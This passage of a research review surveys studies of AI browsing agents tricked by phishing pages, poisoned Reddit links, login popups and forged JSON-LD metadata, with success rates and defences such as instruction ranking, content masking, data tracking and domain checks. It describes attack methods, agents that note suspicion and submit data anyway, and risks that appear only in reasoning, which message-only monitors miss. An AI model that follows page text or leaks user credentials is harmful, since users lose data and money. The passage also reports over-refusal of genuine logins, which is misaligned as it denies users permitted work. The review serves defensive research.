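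In the main test, each of the 12 models received a short message containing the address, along with instructions to act as a security assessor and rate the risk as none, medium or high. No model opened a page. Kong and colleagues judged acceptance from the written answer, but they do not explain how they counted a medium rating.

Averaging their results over the ten situations gives:

| Model | Accepted, original disguises | Accepted, after rewriting |
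|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | Not rewritten |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 85% | Not rewritten |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | Not rewritten |
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | Not rewritten |
| Mistral Small | 98% | Not rewritten |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nearly 100% | Not rewritten |

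The study's headline range of failure rates, 32.9% to 99.9%, uses the figures in the last column where there are any. When a model resisted nearly all the disguises for a situation, the researchers had a program rewrite them until more worked. This more than doubled the failure rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The bottom of the range therefore partly reflects how hard the researchers tried, and even a model that resisted everything at first would still have ended up with a substantial failure rate.

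The messages also described the links as trustworthy. In the parcel situation, for example, the message called the address the official tracking page. This made the task harder, because the model had to overrule a recommendation instead of judging an address with no comment attached. But the instruction to assess risk made the task easier than normal use, since an agent booking a flight normally has no such instruction.

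Kong and colleagues do not report how often the models accepted legitimate addresses. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell whether a model recognized fake addresses or simply rejected too many addresses of any kind. Mixtral accepted nearly every address, so it may not have been evaluating them at all. The sample is also smaller than the figure of 61,845 suggests. Each model judged 315 addresses per situation, five times each, for a total of 3,150 different addresses.

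Models accepted about 61% of the addresses that contained a famous domain and 72% of those that contained a recommendation. Software designed to extract the registrable domain can do so in both cases, so the models misread the addresses. A look-alike domain such as bank-login.example is a different problem, because an agent can identify the domain correctly and still not know who owns it.

The models are also old. The newest with a known release date, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, came out in September 2025, and several date from 2023 or earlier. To check that an agent could open such addresses, the researchers first confirmed that three of the malicious sites contained only advertisements, then had Browser Use visit them, and it opened all three.

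### Following a link from a trusted site

An agent may also find the address itself, on a page it is reading for the user. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this at Columbia University with Computer Use, an agent that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Researchers invented a refrigerator, built a convincing website for it with a credit card form, and wrote Reddit posts that linked to the site. They chose an obscure product so that the agent could find the posts in a search without the researchers flooding busy forums. The agent had a card number and address in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request.

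When the agent started from one of the Reddit posts, it gave the card details to the fake shop in 10 of 10 trials. When the researchers gave it the shop's address directly, it did so in 0 of 10. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although 10 out of 10 is still compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the shop because it trusted Reddit. However, the Reddit post also told the agent to go to the site and finish the user's task there. An agent that started from the link alone presumably never received that instruction, and this could explain the difference just as well. Posting the same text on an unknown website would have distinguished the two explanations.

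The same method led the agent to download and run an untrusted file in 10 of 10 trials, and to send emails from the user's account asking a parent for money or card details in another 10 of 10. These trials also began at the malicious post, so none of the figures accounts for the chance that an agent would find it. The researchers also ran the whole attack, starting from a search, to confirm that it could work.

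### From a popup to a password

LoginTrap measures the next two steps separately. Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information sites, and matched them with 1,175 tasks from Mind2Web, a public collection of realistic website tasks. To each copy they added a popup that presented logging in as necessary to continue. The popup had a close button and a login button, which led to a form that the researchers controlled.

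A click on the login button counted as an entry, and the attack counted as successful if the agent then typed private data from its task background into the form. All the data was synthetic. A malicious page can record text as somebody types it, so counting typed data is reasonable even if the agent never submits the form.

Across four different models, Browser Use agents had an average entry rate of 93% and an average submission rate of 86%. About 92% of the agents that entered the login page therefore went on to give up data. Of all the agents, 7% never clicked and another 7% clicked but did not finish.

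The models were GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (all 2025). Gemini and Claude were the most likely to complete the form after clicking. GPT-4o and DeepSeek stopped partway more often, but according to the action logs they had left the form incomplete, ended early or gone back to the original task. Stopping in these ways is not evidence that an agent detected the fraud, and a later version that is better at filling in forms could leak more information.

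Guo and colleagues then kept GPT-4o as the model and changed the agent software. Browser Use lets the model choose each browser action directly, LiteWebAgent has the model describe an action before a separate step carries it out, and Skyvern divides the work among a planner, an actor and a validator. Entry rates ranged from 84% to 94% and submission rates from 68% to 89%, averaging 79%. A validator that checks a task's progress does not necessarily check for fraud.

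They also report that with Browser Use, all 80 pages worked at least once in nine attempts. This adds little to the 86% success rate. If each attempt has that chance of success, a page would fail all nine less than once in ten million times.

Several features of the experiment raise its rates. The agent starts on the attacker's page, so it never has to choose between that page and the real one. Its task background also contains the private data as plain text. In a product that keeps passwords in a separate password manager, the model could decide to log in and still have nothing to type. Guo and colleagues report no comparison with legitimate login popups, so an agent that logs in whenever a website prompts it to would get the same score as one deceived by the popup.

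The limit of five actions per run probably lowers the submission rate, since an agent could run out of actions before completing the form. But it also leaves the agent little room to look around the site or search for the organisation's real address.

The attack used a popup visible to both people and agents rather than page metadata, so the 86% is not evidence that a false title or JSON-LD field would have the same effect. The researchers also hosted the copies on a local test server, so the experiment did not test whether agents recognise a look-alike domain. Guo and colleagues conclude that defences in the task instructions, the system prompt and a supervisor that reviews actions reduce leaks without ending them, but they publish no figures for this.

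### The same agents with a different trap

*When Bots Take the Bait* covers the same three agent frameworks with the same model, and its rates are lower. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, ran GPT-4o in five frameworks on 500 tasks, using simplified pages for shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. Each page contained a social trick, such as a reward or a claim of authority, and tried to obtain one of four things:

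| What the page tried to get | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unneeded permissions, such as camera access | 80.9% |
| Personal details, such as a home address | 72.0% |
| An untrusted download | 69.9% |
| Sensitive data, such as card or identity numbers | 56.4% |

The overall average of 67.5% gives a click on "Allow" the same weight as the loss of a card number. The last row is the closest match to fake login pages. Browser Use, Skyvern and LiteWebAgent averaged about 54% on that row, compared with 79% in LoginTrap. The two studies asked for somewhat different data and presented the request differently, which was enough to change the rate by 25 points without a change of model.

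The researchers also varied whether a page contradicted what the agent already knew. In one example, the agent's background included Bank of America's genuine domain, and the request came from a misspelled version of it. Contradictions barely reduced the attack's success rate. When the page's demand went against the user's goal, the attack succeeded 53.4% of the time with a contradiction and 55.4% without one. When the demand seemed to fit the goal, the rates were 72.4% and 75.2%. These figures also cover other contradictions, such as a false claim that an account is frozen, so they don't isolate the effect of a mismatched address. But they suggest that an agent can have the correct address and still not compare it with the page's address.

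Persuasion explains only part of the success. In a follow-up test with a course registration form, the agents carried out the harmful extra step 55% of the time when the page gave no reason for it. Adding a sentence that presented the step as part of the registration raised this to 78%. The percentages are consistent with only 12 runs per framework, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The 55% baseline is more relevant to fake login pages, because a plain copy of a bank's form contains no persuasion beyond the form itself.

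Of 824 failed attacks in the main test, 72% failed because the model refused. In the rest, the agent timed out, got stuck or clicked on something that wasn't there. When the researchers repeated four of the most effective combinations on copies of 26 real websites, the success rate fell by 12.4 percentage points, mostly because the agents got lost on more complicated pages. When the researchers left out the runs that failed for lack of skill, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

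### Voicing suspicion and submitting anyway

An agent can describe a site as a probable scam and still give it the user's data. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) built 91 scam sites and ran about 7,500 sessions with four models from 2025. They gave the agents a made-up user profile that included a US social security number, a payment card and a password. Before running any sessions, they published their analysis plan, including the results that would prove them wrong.

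Each model ran with no privacy guidance and with three increasingly strong instructions. The table gives the share of sessions in which critical data reached the attacker:

| Guidance | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| One-line privacy reminder | 36.4% | 47.7% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
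| Phishing checklist | 19.1% | 38.9% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 51.9% |
| Pause and reflect before submitting | 24.0% | 36.1% | 77.4% | 60.7% | 49.4% |

With the strongest instruction, agents that had called the site suspicious still gave up critical data in 35.9% of sessions. Roy and colleagues treat this as their central finding, and it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's written doubts as a warning.

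Agents that expressed suspicion leaked much less often than those that didn't. Roy and colleagues report a gap of 30.2 points, which would put the leak rate in unsuspicious sessions at about 66%, compared with 49.4% overall. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the model or website could explain both the suspicion and the lower leak rate.

Some of the suspicion also came too late. In the example that gives the study its title, Llama 4 Scout wrote that it strongly suspected a scam after it had already submitted the social security number and card details. The 35.9% seems to include both sessions like this and those in which the agent wrote down its doubts before going ahead. If the agent writes a warning before it sends the form, other software could act on it and prevent a loss, but a later warning can only prompt the user to cancel the card.

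The researchers also ran the agents on ten legitimate sites that asked for the same information. They reported no leaks, but this may be true by definition, because they counted a leak only when data reached an attacker's server. The result does not show that the agents could tell legitimate sites from fraudulent ones.

Most of the scam sites came in pairs that differed in a single feature. In some pairs, an injected instruction was visible on one site and hidden in the page's code on the other, where only machines would read it. The leak rates for visible and hidden instructions differed by 1.7 points, which is well within chance. Countdown timers and other signs of urgency, which work well on people, made no significant difference either.

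### Late-2026 models on rebuilt scam sites

The lowest rates come from a study with newer models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, published in November, rebuilt 363 scam sites that victims and authorities had reported, including fake shops, investment schemes and phishing pages. They tested six models on these sites and on 53 legitimate ones. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step the scammer wanted, whatever it wrote to the user:

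| Model | Deceived, all scams | Deceived, credential phishing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 8% |

The agents completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't avoiding fraud by doing nothing. They took the final step in 28% of scams where that step was making a payment, but in only 2% of those where it was giving up credentials, card details or wallet access. The 2% is lower than the rates in the table because the table groups sites by type of fraud rather than by what the last step involved.

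No agent ever submitted a password, one-time code or recovery phrase contained in the user's instructions. In LoginTrap, by contrast, agents typed in data from their task background 86% of the time. Better training between the two generations of models may explain part of the difference, but the test pages were also easier to recognise as fraudulent. Wu, Liu and colleagues made sure that every site displayed a sign of fraud before the final step, adding one themselves to about half of the sites. The agents relied on these signs, and almost all their warnings cited the content of the page. Only 3.2% cited the address alone, and hiding the address from the agents barely changed the results.

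An exact copy of a bank's login page has no suspicious content, such as an 8,000% investment return or a strange fee, so an agent can only recognize it by its address. The agents in ScamWorld used the address less than any other evidence. They were also more likely to fall for a scam with a plausible domain under its own brand name. The low phishing rates are therefore better evidence that agents resist crude scams than that they resist careful imitations.

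As in the study by Roy and colleagues, agents often noticed a problem and went ahead anyway. In 220 of the 492 runs where the agent was deceived (45%), it had first mentioned a specific risk. These agents most often cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead, and sometimes treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that read only its messages would have missed it.

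When Wu, Liu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. 1Password, which sells password management, built its own benchmark for this problem. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, models that recognise phishing pages almost perfectly when asked can still fall for them while working through a user's email. In ScamWorld, adding a sentence to the user's request to remind the model that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 points on the three models that received it.

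### One model, two very different results

GPT-5.6 Luna did far worse in a test from October 2026. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a user's login details for 15 invented services, such as a bank and a health provider. In one part of the test, the user supplied a web address and asked the agent to sign in. The address was sometimes genuine and sometimes fake, with a misspelled name, a different ending or another flaw.

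The average leak rates ran from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. But each average combines runs in which the agent had no help with runs in which it had the service's official domain, or a tool for checking addresses. Separating two of the four conditions gives a clearer picture:

| Model | Leaked, no guidance | Leaked, official domain supplied with an instruction to compare |
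|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.5% | 54.7% |

Luna's 83.3% on CredLeakBench is about 14 times its phishing rate in ScamWorld. Both tests used the same model, so the model's age cannot explain the difference. In ScamWorld, the agent had a task to complete and the page showed signs of fraud, whereas in CredLeakBench the user had asked the agent to log in at the fake page's address, which was often the only clue.

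The invented services also made the unaided test unusually hard. A model may remember Wells Fargo's domain from training, but without a known-good reference it has no way to work out the correct ending for an invented bank's domain. The fake DeBank site used the right name with the wrong ending. In CredLeakBench, sites with this flaw fooled the five commercial models in 34% to 50% of cases, averaged over all conditions.

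A strict definition of phishing also raised the leak rates. In one of every eight phishing cases, the domain was correct and the only fault was an unencrypted connection. Sending a password over such a connection is unsafe, but it isn't the same as sending it to an impostor. Most models leaked in more than 80% of these cases. When Claude Sonnet 5 had the official domain, it still leaked in 12.5% of phishing cases, or one in eight, so it may have caught every wrong domain and missed only the unencrypted pages. Excluding the unencrypted cases would barely change the rate for Luna without guidance, because even if it leaked in all of them, it must have leaked in about 81% of the others.

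Ahmed and colleagues also had the agents sort an inbox that contained a phishing message, without asking them to log in to anything. Every model leaked less. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from an overall average of 31.2% to 1.8%, but it also did not log in for 88.3% of the genuine account requests. The researchers count these as false refusals, though a user who asked only for help sorting email might not want the agent to log in to accounts.

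In the last part of the test, the phishing message concerned a real task, such as an unpaid bill, and the agent could find the genuine address in its stored account records or in an earlier email. The best model, GPT-5 mini, ignored the fake link and logged in at the genuine address in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so, but it never leaked anything. In 722 of 768 cases it flagged the message instead, which scores zero for recovery but warns the user.

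## Defences that separate page metadata from trusted instructions

Only the user and the operator (the company that runs the assistant) should set an assistant's goal. A page's title, description and JSON-LD are claims by the page's author. An assistant can treat them as evidence about the page, but it shouldn't let them determine where it sends a password. This requires the system to keep provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from and who could have written it.

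### One login request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to log in to Example Bank. The search returns bank-login.example, a look-alike domain whose owner has copied the bank's real login page, metadata included. A system that keeps provenance could handle the request like this:

1. The agent's software stores the request and labels it as the user's. The request names a bank but gives no address.
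2. The software fetches the page and takes the domain from the network connection, which the page's text cannot alter. It labels everything on the page, visible or hidden, as written by whoever controls bank-login.example.
3. A model reads the page and reports that the publisher is Example Bank. The label stays attached, so the system stores a claim by the owner of bank-login.example and not a fact about the bank.
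4. The planning model proposes typing the password into the page. Ordinary software outside the model then checks where the proposed destination came from. Its rule accepts login destinations only from the user, the operator or a known-good reference. This one came from a search result, and only the page's own metadata supports it, so the software refuses.
5. The agent tells the user which domain it found and what the page claims, and asks for the bank's address or looks it up elsewhere.

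The system treats the real page at bank.example the same way. Its metadata is identical word for word, so the system can't use it to decide which page to accept. The agent logs in at bank.example only after it has received that address from another source.

No browser maker has published a system that works exactly like this, but several defences enforce parts of it.

### Ranking instructions by source

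One approach is to train the model to give some sources priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking used at OpenAI: the system message comes first, then the developer's message, the user's message and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages. They write the rule as a formula:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

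The model starts with the set of all possible responses (B₀) and applies each source in turn, from highest rank to lowest. Cᵢ is the set of responses consistent with source i. A lower-ranked source can narrow the remaining responses, but the model ignores it if it conflicts with the sources above it.

The formula can fail for login addresses. If a page tells the assistant to recommend bank-login.example, the user's request doesn't rule that address out, because the user didn't name one. The instruction conflicts with what the user wants, but the model can recognise this only if it already knows the bank's domain. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which tool output can provide information but has no authority to issue new instructions.

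To train the ranking, the OpenAI researchers had a second model write attacks into the low-priority message while GPT-5 mini (August 2025) tried to follow the high-priority one. The tasks were simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, and short programs checked the answers. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The training tasks don't teach a model which of two sites belongs to a bank.

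McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, tested 32 model configurations. The models followed the system's rules over a conflicting user's instructions 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over conflicting tool output only 69.6% of the time. In the tool tests, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted every injected instruction, while Qwen 3 235B, from 2025, resisted 5.4% of them.

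On average, the models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information, but only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what the tool had returned. The lower figure is more relevant here because an answer engine that gives out a wrong login address is misreporting information.

### Marking outside text

A developer can also mark outside text as untrusted without changing the model. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's use of "spotlighting", a set of techniques that direct the model to prioritize the user's and system's instructions over the page's.

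In IH-Benchmark, models resisted 63.4% of injected instructions with no warning about tool output, 69.3% with a brief warning and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B barely changed (5.4% to 5.5%). Marking does not guarantee protection, because the model can still ignore the mark, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge a passage's source by its style.

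*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that models may defer to tools because they learn in training to treat tool output as a source of truth. Search results and program output are usually right in training, often more so than the user. This is speculation, but it would explain why the problem is hard to train away, because an answer engine that distrusted everything it looked up would be useless.

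A marker also cannot permanently classify text as instructions or data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message can be either, depending on context. The title "Log in | Example Bank" describes the page when the user wants a summary, but it helps the assistant find where to go when the user wants to log in.

### Detectors and Chrome's other layers

While Chrome's agent is active, a classifier checks every page for indirect prompt injection and blocks actions based on content it judges to be deliberately aimed at the model. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything. Detectors also have to let through legitimate text addressed to AI readers, and they have little to detect on a page that gives no instructions.

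Chrome therefore adds layers that don't depend on recognising an attack. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so an attacker cannot inject text into it directly. The critic should stop an agent that was comparing T-shirts from emailing the user's bank statements. It is less clear whether it would stop the agent from logging in to a fake bank site, because the user asked the agent to log in.

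Another layer limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function with no access to untrusted page content controls which sites go on the lists. Google first released a simpler version with only the second list.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank's, or signs in with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, which would presumably not include a newly registered look-alike domain. Parker gives no success rates for any of these layers, so readers can't tell how much each one contributes.

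### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some research designs prevent untrusted text from selecting an action. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace the untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders before the agent sees it. If the agent needs to know what a customer review says, it asks a second, isolated model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. These answers cannot contain a web address or an instruction.

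None of the tested attacks succeeded when every part of the page was labelled correctly. The agents, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed about as many tasks as before on ten purpose-built websites, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because the agents had less clutter to read.

The guarantee depends on those labels, and a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%. It also protects better against malicious instructions than against false facts. If the agent asks whether a page is Example Bank's official site, a false "yes" still fits the permitted format.

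*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) uses clues in a page's structure, such as a "Reviews" heading, to work out who probably wrote each part, so site owners don't have to label anything. It removes outside text that the task doesn't require and makes the rest read-only. Another check decides which buttons and fields the task needs, looking at each one without the rest of the page. The average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about a ninth, from 29.9% to 26.6%.

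The security consultancy Trail of Bits recommends a blunter rule in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The browser would list every website the agent has read in a session. After reading one site, the agent could contact only that site, and after reading several it could contact none. A web search would count as several sites, so an agent that had just searched for a bank could not open any of the results. This is safe, but users would have to open the results themselves.

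Nikolić's and Villa's teams both assume that the website is honest, and aim to protect a real shop's customers from a malicious review or advertisement. On bank-login.example, the fraudster owns the site, so the title and JSON-LD would count as the site's own trusted content.

### INTACT

INTACT, from October 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to stop a page's wording from affecting what an agent can do. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and quotes OpenAI's concession that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

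Browsers already enforce limits on what each element of a page can do. A link can open another page and a form can submit data, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever it says. An agent that reads the whole page as text loses this distinction, and a sentence in the paragraph can persuade it to click the link. INTACT restores the limits in four steps:

1. As the page loads, it records which company's script created or changed each element.
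2. It lists what each element can do, such as accept a click or take typed text.
3. It shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of earlier operations. The log contains no text from other elements.
4. Ordinary software carries out the resulting plan. It rejects any operation that the element doesn't support and asks the user before acting on an element from a third party, such as an advertiser.

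Under these rules, an instruction in a description tag or a JSON-LD block could not cause a click, because neither can be clicked and the assistant never uses their text when deciding whether to click another element.

Of the elements that third parties had created or changed on 1,270 real homepages, the browser's own records wrongly attributed 58.7% to the site itself. Chrome hides embedded frames that come from unrelated websites, but Iqbal points out that text written into the main page by an outside script would pass that check.

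For the main test, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 pages and told the model, GPT-6 Luna (2026), to follow injected instructions. He compared INTACT with a conventional planner that reads the whole page at once:

| What the attacker wanted | Conventional planner followed the attack | Attack got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|
| A click on some other element (545 pages) | 74% | 1.5% |
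| Page data typed into the attacker's own field (546 pages) | 72% | 24% |
| Both (1,091 pages) | 73.1% | 12.8% |

The last column is not an attack success rate, because each of those attacks could at most trigger a request for the user's consent, and INTACT never copied the full data the attacker wanted. In most of the 24%, the model proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looks harmless on its own.

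The protection then depends on the user refusing. INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, 58 of them because of a cookie banner or similar dialog. Users who are used to approving these requests may approve an attack too.

The reported loss on ordinary tasks is 3.7%, or 40 tasks for which only the conventional planner chose suitable elements. But the judge, also GPT-6 Luna, reached a verdict on both plans for only 611 tasks, and 40 is 6.5% of those. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test measured only whether they looked right. Planning cost 2.1 times as much and took 34 times as long, with a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds.

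INTACT also depends on the site owner being honest. On a fake bank's login page, the password field belongs to the site and accepts text, so INTACT would not stop the assistant from filling it in.

### Forged data that contains no instruction

The main objection to this work on instructions is that an attacker may not need to give the model any. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a model can mistake an attacker's text for trusted data.

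An agent's tools return trusted and untrusted data together. When a tool fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that resembles a second email from someone the user trusts. The model may read this as two emails, even though the mail software treats it as one.

Choi and colleagues express this in symbols. I is the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the text that the attacker adds to it. The attack works when:

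LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

In this attack, the model treats the attacker's text as part of the trusted data, whereas in an ordinary injection it treats the text as part of the trusted instructions. The agent is still doing what the user asked, but with false information, so a check that compares its actions with the user's request will not detect the attack.

They tried 108 of these attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and office work:

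| Defence | Data injection success rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Injection detector (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Model that compares actions with the user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 45.4% |
| Planning before reading outside data (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes in the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| Separate model for untrusted text (CaMeL, no policies) | 25.0% |
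| Data tracking (CaMeL, normal) | 23.1% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions (Progent) | 22.2% |
| Data tracking (CaMeL, strict) | 0% |

Ordinary instruction injections succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of 935 attempts, depending on the defence, and in 0.2% with no added defence. A developer who tested the agent only on these would have thought it was nearly immune.

The detector caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 for human review and gave the right reason for one of those 14.

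Strict data tracking is similar to the system in the Example Bank walk-through. It labels each value with its source and checks the label before an action uses the value. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. The normal version stopped far fewer attacks because a bug removed a value's label when the reading model extracted it from a page or email. Random codes are a partial defence, but the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks with them.

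The attacks also worked on real products. A planted product review could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser click a button of the attacker's choice. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but did not specify which button it would click. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

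### The same problem with an "official site" claim

Falsely claiming to be an official site is even simpler, because the attacker doesn't have to disguise any text. Whoever writes a page is supposed to fill in its publisher field, and the fake DeBank page named the real DeBank domain there. The JSON-LD is valid and software reads it correctly, but the assistant makes a mistake if it treats the field as a record of who runs the page.

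Strictly speaking, this falls outside Choi and colleagues' definition because the text is not presented as coming from the tool. The 49.1% therefore does not estimate how often a false publisher claim would work. But in both cases, the page gives no instruction and the agent continues the user's task, while false information determines where it goes.

Strict tracking could block the claim if its policy barred the agent from taking login addresses from web pages. The agent would then need another source for the address.

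### Metadata as weak evidence

Ignoring metadata would discard some useful information. In *CoGReV*, Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti (2026) tested how much metadata helps a phishing classifier. They checked 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, for meta tags such as a description, keywords or an author. They found tags on 50.52% of the legitimate addresses but only 9.95% of the phishing ones.

A page with tags is more likely to be legitimate than one without. Still, in a sample where half the pages were phishing pages, about one in six of the pages with tags was a phishing page.

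Four conventional machine-learning classifiers first judged 2,286 of the addresses. The researchers then added a rule that changed a verdict from "phishing" to "legitimate" if the page had meta tags. In one version, the rule applied only when the classifier was in doubt, meaning that it put the probability of phishing between 50% and 62%. In the other, it applied to every phishing verdict:

| Use of metadata | False alarms | Missed phishing |
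|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 223 |
| Doubtful cases only | 191 | 233 |
| Every phishing verdict | 147 | 629 |

Using metadata in doubtful cases removed 15 false alarms and added 10 missed detections. Trusting it freely removed 59 false alarms but added 406 missed detections, about seven for each false alarm avoided. These totals cover all four classifiers, so one phishing page can count up to four times.

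Even the cautious version isn't obviously worth using, since a missed phishing page usually does more harm than a false alarm. Its small benefit could also disappear, because the rule checks only whether tags exist, and Sen and colleagues call metadata a weak feature that attackers can fake. They also do not explain how they treated phishing pages that had gone offline, which might have been counted as pages without tags and made the difference look larger than it is.

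An assistant should probably use metadata even more narrowly. It has reason to look more closely when the publisher field names a different domain from the page's own, but a matching field offers hardly any reassurance.

### Signed metadata

A digital signature could make metadata harder to forge. The publisher signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA, an industry standard, already does this for photographs and other media. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar chain of signatures for web content, to record where it came from and how much human supervision it had. The proposal is about AI-written content in general, not login pages.

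A signed claim can still be false, because a signature only shows who made it. A fraudster who owns bank-login.example can create a key and produce a valid signature on the statement that the page belongs to Example Bank. The fraudster might also copy metadata that the real bank had signed, and the signature would still be valid unless it covered the page's address as well as its text.

Software outside the model would have to check the signature, because a model that only reads the words "signed by Example Bank" is still trusting text. The software would also need to know beforehand which key belongs to the bank, which is no easier than knowing the bank's domain.

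## Defences that verify the destination

Even if a false page misleads an assistant, a separate check on where the user's password is going can keep it safe. Separating instructions from data doesn't provide that check when a fraudster owns the whole page. During a login, software can first compare the address with a known-good reference, then screen it for signs of fraud and release the password only to the right domain, after which the user can approve or refuse.

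### Comparing the address with a reference

When a user asks to log in to Example Bank, ordinary software can apply this rule:

Accept u only if d(u) ∈ R(o)

Here u is the page's address, d(u) is its registrable domain, o is the organisation the user named, and R(o) is the set of domains known to belong to that organisation. For Example Bank, R(o) contains only bank.example, so login.bank.example passes and bank-login.example fails, regardless of either page's content or metadata.

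A model can attempt the same comparison. None of the 26 models in Zscaler's test accepted the fake DeBank page when they also received the official site. But some models in CredLeakBench sent passwords to the wrong domain even when they had the right one, so software should make the final comparison.

Filling R(o) is difficult. The simplest source is the user's own records. A bookmark or a login saved in a password manager contains a domain the user has used before, and nobody can change it by publishing a web page. These records don't help on a first visit, though, and a bookmark saved from a bad search result will keep pointing to the wrong domain.

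A bank card or paper statement often shows the bank's web address or phone number. A poisoned search result can't alter these details because the bank sent them by post. However, the assistant can't see them, so the user has to type the address, and a typing error may lead to a look-alike domain registered to exploit such mistakes.

An assistant could check an official register without involving the user. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in the US and the Financial Conduct Authority in the UK publish registers of financial firms, with web addresses for many of them. Entries can be out of date, and a register of banks doesn't cover shops or cryptocurrency services. Some domain endings provide a similar check. For example, only verified banks and related organisations can register names under .bank.

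Google has built a weaker check into Chrome's agent. According to Parker, when the model writes an address itself, software allows only known, public ones. The rule is meant to stop the model from leaking private information inside an address, but it should also block many invented addresses. The check doesn't establish who owns a page, so a phishing page in a search index might still pass.

### Smaller organisations

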